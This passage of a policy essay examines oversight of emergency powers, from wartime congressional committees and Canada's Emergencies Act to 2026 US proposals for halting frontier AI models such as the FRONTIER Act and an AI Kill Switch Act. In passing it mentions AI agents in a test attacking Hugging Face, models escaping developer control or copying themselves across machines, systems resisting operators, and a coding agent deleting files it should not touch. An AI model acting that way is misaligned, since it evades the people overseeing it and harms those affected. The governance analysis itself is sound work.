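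This does not protect against a president who wants the body to fail, perhaps because it is about to act against a company he favours. The Congressional Research Service also warns that such rules may slow an agency down or stop it from acting. A reasonable compromise is to let the chair issue a short-term first order alone and require four votes only to extend it.

Congress can keep investigations independent of the president even if it has to leave him the power to give orders. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, citing an earlier case that counted investigating and informing among them. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a fifteen-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the holder of this office could not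 carry out the laws, because Congress could remove him. So a congressional AI office could test models and publish its findings, but it could not suspend a model. It could also investigate AI-driven hacking, a job for which Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board, according to CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026). Congress could still abolish such an office, as it effectively did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

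The president cannot dismiss state or foreign officials. Gadinis mentions that California requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and published a flaw in its safeguards. These bodies answer to their own politicians, Congress can override state law, and neither California nor Britain can stop an American company from running a model elsewhere. They are most useful as a second source of evidence when the federal body has lost its members or is unwilling to act.

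Gadinis would rather rely on a private standards board and limit government regulators to a veto over its membership. That might work for routine audits, but a standards board cannot order a company to stop, and private boards can lose their members too. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days he was back and most of the directors had left.

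### Sunstein's commission

In preliminary notes titled *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a federal AI commission with several members and a chair, and considers five a good number. The commission could investigate, require reports from companies, write rules, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein sees a good argument for making it independent but thinks Congress probably cannot do so after *Slaughter*. Instead, the president might publicly agree to dismiss members only for cause.

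Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce the promise. It would have some value, because breaking it would make the news, and a president who had made it might hesitate to break it. But it would not bind the next president, and the FTC's members lost their posts despite a law that protected them. A president inclined to abuse the commission would also be more likely to break the promise.

Five members would still be better than one, because they can dissent in public and a president who wants a different answer has to dismiss members by name. The proposal does not mention terms of office, party balance, industry ties or a closing date, so it lacks many of the rules that would keep the commission from entrenching itself. Sunstein also raises the possibility of requiring AI companies to fund the commission. That would free it from annual budget votes, but those votes are one of the few ways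 Congress can discipline an agency whose members it cannot dismiss.

His most doubtful point is that he would only "probably" subject emergency orders to judicial review. If the president can dismiss every commissioner, the courts are the only body he cannot replace that can overturn an order, so an AI law should guarantee their review.

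## Which forms of scrutiny have restrained crisis bodies?

A president cannot replace the judges who review an emergency order, but the judges often rule after the order has had its effect. Legislative committees and watchdogs can start sooner, though they usually have to persuade others to act on what they find. Since 1988, Canada has required a public inquiry after every national emergency.

### Two Senate committees

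On 1 March 1941, nine months before the United States entered the Second World War, the Senate created a special committee to investigate defence contracts. Harry Truman, then a little-known senator, had proposed it and became its chairman. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*, the senators began by visiting nine army camps and found that overspending was normal. The camp at Indiantown Gap, Pennsylvania, cost more than ten times the original estimate. The army responded to their report by changing how it awarded contracts.

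The Truman Committee gathered evidence from the public as well as the army. Truman went on the radio to ask for evidence of wrongdoing, and thousands of people wrote in. Employees at Wright Aeronautical, which made aircraft engines, described managers hiding the paperwork on bad parts in order to ship them. Some army officials called such letters insubordination.

According to the U.S. Senate, senior officers had opposed the committee from the start because they remembered a Civil War committee that had caused trouble for President Lincoln. Truman had studied that committee's reports, and he kept mostly to contracts, shortages and waste and did not try to direct battles. After Pearl Harbor, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to dissolve his committee, but the Senate kept extending it. By 1948 it had held more than 400 hearings and issued 51 reports, according to the University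 of Delaware Library's *Same Issue, Different Committee*.

The committee had no power to issue orders. Its reports had an effect because the army was still signing contracts and could change later ones. The Senate's historians credit the committee with saving billions of dollars, but any such total depends on a guess about how much waste would have continued without it.

The Truman Committee, the most respected watchdog of the war, did not investigate everything. Critics said it avoided complaints that military contractors discriminated against Black workers. In June 1943 its investigators asked about a huge plant being built in Washington State, and Truman agreed to drop the matter at the request of the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. The plant was going to make plutonium for the atomic bomb as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that most resembles an emergency AI body.

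The Church Committee, chaired by Senator Frank Church, investigated this kind of secret work, but decades late. The Senate created it in January 1975 after *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* describes a staff of up to 150, about 800 witnesses and 110,000 documents. President Gerald Ford had promised to cooperate. Investigators used the agencies' internal reviews of past misconduct to work out what else to ask for. The committee held most hearings in private and a few on television.

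They discovered that the government went on collecting international telegrams after the Office of Censorship closed in 1945. During the war, military censors at the telegraph companies had passed foreign targets' messages to intelligence officers. In August 1945, the month that Byron Price ended censorship, the army asked the companies to keep supplying copies of international telegrams. The companies did so for almost thirty years, first for the army and later for the National Security Agency (NSA), under a programme called SHAMROCK. The defence secretary ended it in May 1975, while the committee was investigating.

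The Church Committee published its final report in April 1976, with 96 recommendations. The Senate then created a permanent intelligence committee, and in 1978 Congress required the government to get warrants from a new secret court for national security wiretaps. The Senate committee and the court still exist. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 executive order on intelligence lasted only until 1981. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) concludes that surveillance of citizens went from routine to exceptional and came under real oversight. That conclusion is fair for the late 1970s but too generous for the years when the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk.

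The permanent committee was meant to prevent another SHAMROCK, but when Edward Snowden disclosed the phone records programme in 2013, the leaders of both chambers' intelligence committees already knew about it and defended it. Members who oversee an agency's secret work for years can come to share its outlook, as members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. The Church Committee lasted sixteen months and had no relationship with the agencies to protect.

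### Watchdogs for the bank rescue

In October 2008, Congress let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to rescue the financial system and created two watchdogs in the same law. The Congressional Oversight Panel, whose five members were chosen by leaders of both parties in Congress, could hold hearings and publish reports but could not issue subpoenas. The office of the special inspector general, known as SIGTARP, could issue subpoenas and had auditors and criminal investigators.

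The panel worked quickly. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for bank shares and other securities worth about $176 billion, although officials had said the purchases were at or near full value. That July it examined the warrants that banks had given the Treasury, which were rights to buy the banks' shares later at a fixed price. Eleven banks had bought theirs back for about two-thirds of what the panel thought they were worth. Later sales came much closer to the panel's estimates. The recovery in bank shares may explain part of the improvement, but the Treasury was also negotiating those sales after the panel had published an independent valuation.

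SIGTARP's prosecutions show that it could police the people who received public money, but they are weak evidence that it restrained the officials who handed it out. Its *Letter from the Special Inspector General* (2024) counts more than $11.4 billion recovered and 476 defendants, 328 of whom went to prison, including 75 bankers. Most of these people had cheated the rescue or a bank. In one of the last cases, prosecutors charged the owner of a demolition firm with billing Detroit for dirt that he had obtained free from contaminated sites. SIGTARP's audits came closer to restraining officials. For example, it found that state agencies running one programme had wasted $11 million on a Mercedes, parties and other perks.

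The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's permanent auditor, also checked the rescue every year. It made more than 70 recommendations and reports that the Treasury adopted most of them.

The two new watchdogs closed under different rules. The panel ended on a fixed schedule in April 2011, when banks and other firms still owed the Treasury roughly $146 billion, according to HousingWire. SIGTARP's term depended on how long the Treasury held rescue assets, so it lasted until the programmes finished and issued its last quarterly report in early 2024. It could not issue emergency orders and its term was tied to the programmes it oversaw, so its fifteen years were less of a concern than they would be for most crisis offices. An AI law could likewise tie a watchdog's term to the emergency body it oversees, and keep the watchdog open for a year or two after that body shuts, when the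 files are easiest to lose.

SIGTARP was easier to silence than the panel. In 2009 the Treasury questioned whether the inspector general was independent of the Treasury secretary, then dropped the matter. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night. He could not have dismissed the panel's members that way, because Congress appointed them and the panel only investigated and reported.

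### What judges will decide

In 1942 the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast, and the government held them in camps. The Supreme Court decided two cases about this on 18 December 1944. Fred Korematsu had been convicted for staying in California after the army ordered him out. The justices upheld his conviction by six votes to three because they accepted the army's judgement that it had no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. In *Ex parte Endo*, they ruled unanimously that the government could not keep Mitsuye Endo in a camp.

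The government had admitted that Endo was loyal, so the justices only had to decide whether anyone had authorised the detention of loyal citizens. They found that nobody had. To rule for Korematsu, they would have had to reject the army's claims about the danger, and the government held most of the evidence. It later emerged that government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports that undercut those claims, and in 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction.

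Endo won her case, but the ruling came more than two years after she went to court in July 1942. Officials had offered to release her if she stayed away from the West Coast. Accepting might have ended the case, so she refused and remained in a camp. The army announced the end of the exclusion of Japanese Americans the day before the ruling.

The Court was much faster in 1952. Truman, by then president, seized the country's steel mills on 8 April, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. On 2 June the justices ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the framers probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Truman returned the mills immediately after the ruling.

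Judges have let emergency powers outlast a crisis when Congress clearly granted them. Wartime rent control was still in force in July 1947, six months after Truman had proclaimed the end of hostilities, when a Cleveland landlord demanded higher rents. In *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), the Court unanimously upheld the controls because the war had caused the housing shortage and Congress could deal with its effects. Justice Jackson concurred reluctantly, warning that if war powers lasted as long as the effects of war, they would be as permanent as the war debts. No later ruling ended the controls, which Congress gradually phased out.

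Britain's wartime identity cards ended after a court case that the objector lost. The 1939 law that created them applied until the government declared the emergency over, which it had not done by December 1950. That month a police constable, Harold Muckle, stopped a driver named Clarence Willcock and demanded his card. Willcock refused, and magistrates convicted him but did not punish him. In *Willcock v. Muckle* (1951) a court of seven judges upheld the conviction, but the lord chief justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for routinely demanding cards under a law meant for wartime security. Winston Churchill's new government abolished the cards in February 1952. Goddard's remarks were probably only part of the reason, because the government also wanted to save money.

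In 2026 the US Supreme Court again ruled on whether a law granted a power, without judging the emergency itself. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used a 1977 law on emergency economic powers to impose tariffs. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that on 20 February the Court ruled six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* (Paul, Weiss, 2026) explains that the main distinction is between the power to "regulate" imports, which the law gives the president, and the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The majority claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield, 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*) and did not decide whether a trade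 deficit is an emergency.

Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in May and August 2025 but let the government keep collecting them during its appeals. By February 2026 it had collected more than $130 billion, and it imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of the Supreme Court's ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The ruling still restrained the president. The power he lost was open-ended, while the replacement law caps tariffs at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

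American judges have therefore checked officials fairly well when they claimed powers that no law gave them, but poorly when they exaggerated a danger. An AI law that lists the orders officials may issue would let judges decide whether an order is authorized, which is the kind of question they answer well. Under a law that allowed "any necessary measures", a company challenging an order would have to prove that its model was not dangerous.

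### A court that hears one side

After the Church Committee, Congress created a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, that approves surveillance before it happens. Its judges can see classified evidence, which solves one problem with ordinary courts. But the target does not know about the case, so normally only the government's lawyers appear.

The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 21 of tens of thousands of applications in roughly its first forty years, according to The Washington Times (2018). In 2017 it denied 26 in full and 50 in part. A change in counting may explain some of that increase. Since 2015 the law has required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which includes applications that judges altered or discouraged before the government formally filed them.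 Counted this way, 157 orders were granted as proposed in 2025, 82 were modified, 15 were denied in part and 3 were denied in full (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Judges therefore changed or refused about 39 percent, including the roughly 1 percent they denied in full.

Calling the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a "rubber stamp" is too harsh, because a government that knows what the judges will accept has little reason to ask for more. But the court's low refusal rate could also mean that its judges have no way of spotting bad applications, and two episodes suggest that this problem is real. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved. From 2006 the court's judges also repeatedly approved the bulk collection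 of phone records. In 2015, after Snowden's disclosures, an ordinary appeals court heard lawyers for both sides and ruled that the law had never allowed the programme.

Congress has since let the judges call on outside lawyers in important cases. An AI body that needs secret hearings, for example because the evidence describes how to make a model dangerous, should have an outside lawyer in every case. The company may be able to argue for itself, but its customers, its rivals and anyone the model might harm will not be at the hearing.

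### Canada's compulsory inquiry

Canada's Parliament wanted judges to examine the cabinet's grounds for declaring an emergency as well as questions of law. The Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, which had let the cabinet take almost any step in wartime, including interning Japanese Canadians, simply by proclaiming an emergency. The first draft of the new act would have required only that the cabinet be "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Legislators changed this to a belief on "reasonable grounds" so that courts could review it, as Justice Richard Mosley explains in the Federal Court's *Amended Reasons for Judgment* (2024).

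Under Canada's *Emergencies Act*, either house of Parliament can revoke a declaration of emergency. A committee of both houses can revoke or amend orders that the government keeps secret. Section 63 requires the cabinet to start an inquiry within 60 days of an emergency's end, and Parliament must have the report within 360 days. The inquiry is required even if no minister admits that something went wrong.

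The cabinet first used the law on 14 February 2022. Truckers and others protesting against Covid-19 rules had blocked central Ottawa for more than two weeks and had also blocked several border crossings. The government banned some public gatherings and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts. The House of Commons approved the emergency declaration, and the cabinet revoked it on 23 February, while the Senate was still debating it.

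The cabinet appointed Paul Rouleau, an appeal court judge, to lead the inquiry. His commission received about 85,000 documents and heard 76 witnesses, including the prime minister (Public Order Emergency Commission, 2023). It reported on 17 February 2023, one day before the deadline. Rouleau concluded that the government had met the law's very high threshold, but said that he had reached this view reluctantly, that the facts were not overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree (CTV News, *Read the full transcript of Emergencies Act inquiry commissioner Paul Rouleau's statement*). He also criticised the bank freezes, because people who had stopped protesting had no clear way to get their accounts back.

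Rouleau had doubted whether he should judge the declaration. Goldenberg argued in the *Manitoba Law Journal* that the inquiry should not judge its legality. That view is reasonable because the public may treat a commissioner's non-binding opinion as a verdict. The courts later disagreed with Rouleau's conclusion. In January 2024 Mosley ruled that there had been no national emergency, and in January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal confirmed that the declaration was unlawful and that the measures had violated protesters' rights (*2026 FCA 6*).

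The disagreement was partly over definitions. The law requires a threat of serious violence against people or property. The government counted economic damage from the blockades, but the appeal judges held that this was not violence. They also looked at what the cabinet had known. Canada's intelligence service had advised that the protests did not threaten the country's security. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), whose author had helped one challenger's lawyers, notes that the final memo to the prime minister promised a more detailed threat assessment separately, but the country's top civil servant told the Rouleau inquiry that no written one had followed.

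That testimony reached the judges because they allowed the challengers to use evidence from the inquiry. At the start of the case the government had disclosed very little and claimed cabinet secrecy. The inquiry ended up supporting the government, but the evidence it obtained helped the challengers win in court. It obtained this evidence partly because the cabinet chose to give Rouleau the information ministers had considered, though not its legal advice. A future cabinet might refuse, so a law that copies the Canadian model should guarantee access to such information.

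The government also argued that the case was pointless because the emergency had ended. Mosley heard it anyway, reasoning that otherwise any government could escape review by revoking a declaration before a judge could hear the challenge.

On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill (2026), *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). The government complains of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The complaint is a serious one here because officials dealing with an escaped AI system would also have to act before they knew much. But the appeal court said the test was whether the cabinet's belief was reasonable on the evidence it had, and the assessment was already missing when the cabinet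 acted. *Canadian Courts Are Holding the Line on National Emergency Powers* (Jain, 2026) contrasts this approach with that of American courts, which often treat a president's view of national security as beyond their review.

### During the crisis and afterwards

The delays vary enormously:

| Scrutiny | Measure began | Time to result | Was the measure still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown* ruling on the steel mills | April 1952 | 8 weeks | Yes |
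| Congressional Oversight Panel's valuation | October 2008 | 4 months | Yes |
| Supreme Court ruling on tariffs | April 2025, for the widest tariffs | Over 10 months | Yes |
| Rouleau inquiry | February 2022 | 1 year | No |
| First Canadian court ruling | February 2022 | 23 months | No |
| *Endo* ruling on the camps | 1942 | Over 2 years | Yes, but the army had just announced its end |
| Church Committee on SHAMROCK | August 1945 | 30 years | It ended during the investigation |

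Scrutiny during a crisis mostly changed how officials behaved. The army rewrote its contracts, and the Treasury got better prices. The rules for future crises changed mostly through scrutiny afterwards, as with the 1978 surveillance law and the Canadian courts' strict reading of "violence". The steel and tariff cases changed both, because the affected companies knew about the orders, could afford lawyers and had a clear legal question for the judges.

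The combination with the best record is a body outside the executive that can see the files during the crisis, followed by an automatic inquiry whose evidence courts can use. Canada came closest to this in 2022, and its emergency lasted nine days. That is only one case, and the emergency ended mainly because police had cleared the streets. The committee reviewing the emergency started too late to affect it. A legislature could avoid this delay by appointing the members of an AI review committee and giving them security clearances before any emergency begins.

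Dealings that nobody has a reason to challenge pose the greater risk. A company whose model officials suspend will probably sue within days, as the steelmakers did. The telegraph companies never sued over SHAMROCK because they had agreed to it, and their customers did not know about it. An emergency body that quietly asked AI developers for their users' data, or for a change to a model's behaviour, could get the same cooperation. A review committee would need to see those requests as well as the formal orders.

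## How do the emergency AI powers used and proposed in 2026 measure up?

The US government restricted AI models in June 2026 by formal order and by informal request, before Congress had passed any law on AI emergencies. It relied on powers over trade and government purchasing that Congress had created for other purposes. Legislators and AI companies have since proposed powers designed for AI emergencies. The most detailed proposal, section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, would limit individual orders more tightly than most earlier crisis laws did, but it would not limit how long the power to issue them lasts.

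### The June export controls

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government test their models' hacking abilities. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes the arrangement as voluntary, with access up to 30 days before a wider release. Ten days later the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed a mandatory requirement on Anthropic through an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees. American export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export.

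Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Online services rarely know their customers' nationalities, so a rule restricting foreigners can easily end up restricting everyone. Commerce then allowed release to specific trusted partners. It ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

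The controls were brief and covered two models from one developer, but the procedure was much worse. The government did not publish the order, so customers could not find out what danger had justified it. In a commentary, LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, objects that officials used legally questionable powers "with no due process for the affected company" and wants Congress to fix this quickly. A court challenge would have been hard because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the procedural law that companies normally use to challenge agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that officials exceeded their powers. The argument about officials' powers had some force here because the order was, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), an unprecedented extension of export law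 to the mere use of an AI model.

Lutnick announced the end of the controls in a post on X. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it published the repairs required before the aircraft could fly again, but the public had no such list for Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. A company that wants its main product back may accept terms it would otherwise contest, and outsiders cannot tell whether those terms had anything to do with safety.

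The government asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. A request needs no formal finding, has no expiry date and gives a judge nothing to review. The telegraph companies' help with the SHAMROCK surveillance program also began with a request, when the army asked for copies of telegrams in 1945.

Anthropic had already clashed with the administration over military uses of its models. The Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers whose products could let an adversary into government systems. Leodex's *Trump administration freezes Anthropic's frontier AI models over export controls* reports that the label was a response to the company's limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, not to a security breach, and that federal agencies had to stop using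 Anthropic's products in February 2026. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that month.

Mythos did have unusual hacking abilities, so the dispute does not prove that the export controls were a pretext. But a government that has publicly quarrelled with a company is badly placed to be the only judge of whether that company's product is dangerous.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

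Eight days before the export controls, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law on frontier AI called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, the government would license private verifiers to assess the largest developers. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the plan, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product if a verifier found it too dangerous to release.

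The draft's best-known time limit was on its preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year ban on state laws about AI development and reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The expiry date is a clever use of a sunset clause because developers who want one national rule would have to return to Congress after three years, and legislators could demand better safety rules in exchange for an extension. A sunset clause is more likely to produce a real vote when a powerful group needs the renewal.

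Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, describes it as the core of the June draft "with a big stick attached", referring to section 8, which lets the Commerce secretary halt a model without first going to court.

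The new bill also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, but narrowed the ban to state rules on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists the laws the ban targets, including SB 53, California's incident-reporting law. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports instead. Officials whom the president can't dismiss would then still get some evidence, but under rules written by a federal official.

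### How a section 8 order would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the bill, the secretary may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a covered model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only harm that results from the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

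The word "imminent" does little to narrow the bill's trigger. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present even if the harm is years away. A model that might help somebody build a biological weapon in 2030 arguably presents that risk today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly. Sponsors could settle the question by requiring evidence that the harm is likely within a set period, such as 90 days.

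An order would typically begin as a provisional one. To issue it, the secretary needs only a preliminary determination. He can skip the usual notice to the developer if there is no time, but he must explain why in writing. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide after receiving the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. A developer that asks for a hearing on the second day could therefore be free of the order by day 39, unless a final order has replaced it.

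A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time of renewal. Keeping a model suspended for a full year would therefore take the original finding and at least three new ones. By contrast, legislators in Northern Ireland renewed the Special Powers Act year after year without anyone having to show that the violence was continuing.

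The rules for ending an order are the strongest part of section 8. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once the model meets those criteria, and must answer a developer's application within 14 days. After a provisional order lapses, he can't issue a similar one unless the facts are materially different, so he could not simply replace an expired order the next day, as some governments have done with emergency declarations. Within three days of issuing any order, he must send it to four congressional committees with the reasons and any technical assessment.

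The bill's weakest part is that the secretary makes the finding, renews the order and judges whether the developer has met the criteria. He must consult an under secretary for AI security, whom he appoints, but he need not follow the advice or show it to Congress. He can also choose the officer who conducts the hearing. After *Trump v. Slaughter* an independent commission may not be possible, but Congress could still ask for the under secretary's written opinion to go to the committees. People outside the department would then learn of any disagreement, much as outsiders learned of the safety experts' doubts about the Detroit reactor from one commissioner.

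Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If he let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, nobody could ever challenge it except on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under section 8 they would have ended without a ruling on whether the danger was real. In Canada, Justice Mosley refused to let the government escape review by ending an emergency early. Sponsors could prevent the same escape by letting developers sue over a provisional order after it has ended.

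Once an order is final, the federal trial court in Washington, DC, must set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit challenging it. The court could overturn the order only if the order was arbitrary or unlawful, so it would defer to the secretary on most doubts about the danger. The order stays in force during the case unless the court rules otherwise.

Section 8 is also meant to stop officials from getting around it. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could go to court to block any other attempt. Britain's Coronavirus Act had no similar provision, which is why its expiry date had no effect on the lockdowns.

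But the rule depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick cited diversion when he lifted the June controls, and an official could cite it to impose new ones without mentioning catastrophe. A court would then have to decide what the real reason was, which American judges have been reluctant to do in security cases. A stronger rule would cover any order that in effect halts a frontier model, with listed exceptions for ordinary export cases.

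Obernolte says the bill keeps regulation up to date "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will die when the new Congress begins.

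### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to build the technical means to stop their models. Many emergency powers would work only if such means exist. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connects it to OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in a few days earlier. The act would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose computing would cost more than $100 million. The secretary of homeland security would have to update those definitions every year, so the department could widen its own reach without a vote in Congress.

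The bill handles the choice of measures better than the FRONTIER Act does. The secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident. When writing rules for companies, the secretary must consider a series of increasingly strict steps: slowing a model down, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, and shutting it down. The secretary must also consider moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, the step that would matter most to a hospital using a suspended model. These steps are close to the escalating response that Gruetzemacher recommends for AI systems that resist their operators.

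The trigger is both too narrow and too broad. The secretary can act only after a "covered incident" has occurred, and the definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The bill's sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents responsible were in an OpenAI test, so Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical attack would not appear to trigger the power. Outside testing, a covered incident includes any case of a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. A coding agent that deleted files it was supposed to leave alone might qualify.

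A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in effect in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days of its issue. This gets the company before judges faster than section 8 does, but it may be the only opportunity for court review. The order has no end date, the secretary never has to find that the danger continues, and the bill contains no procedure for lifting an order after a repair. A company that fixed its model on day 90 would have to rely on the secretary to lift the order voluntarily.

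A shutdown order under this bill could last for decades, as the 1979 emergency over Iran has, with even less attention. The company would have as little reason to make repairs as Iraq had to satisfy UN weapons inspectors.

The fines are also badly scaled to company size. A company that defies an order risks up to $20 million a day, which is about fifteen days' revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year but less than four hours' revenue for one that makes $50 billion. The largest companies might lose more by obeying an order than by ignoring it, at least until the attorney general persuaded a court to intervene. The FRONTIER Act's fine is lower, at $10 million per violation per day, but anyone who wilfully violates an order also faces up to ten years in prison.

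In a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, defends the bill by saying that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". He argues that customers will trust agents with more important work if somebody can stop them. This is a good argument for requiring a shutdown capability, which could be permanent without concentrating much power. It has little bearing on whether an official should be able to keep a model off indefinitely.

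The British amendment would let a minister switch off data centres as well as AI systems. An order to shut down a data centre would cause more disruption, because it would also stop the work of other customers, who can number in the thousands. Such a shutdown could still be the only option against a system that had copied itself onto many machines, so a law might reserve the power for cases where a company cannot stop its own model.

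### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic, which had faced the June controls, wanted judges involved from the start. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The government would have to prove this to a court, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

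Safety advocates were furious about the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim is probably right about existing law, since Lutnick cut off two models in a day without asking a judge. But the lack of a judge's approval was also what was wrong with the June controls, and a court is the best protection against an official who wants to extend his own order.

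Going to court first can be quick. American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and an order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days. An emergency AI law could similarly let the secretary act at once, with the order lapsing unless a judge confirms it within 14 days. That would be much faster than section 8's route to court and would still have let Commerce act on 12 June.

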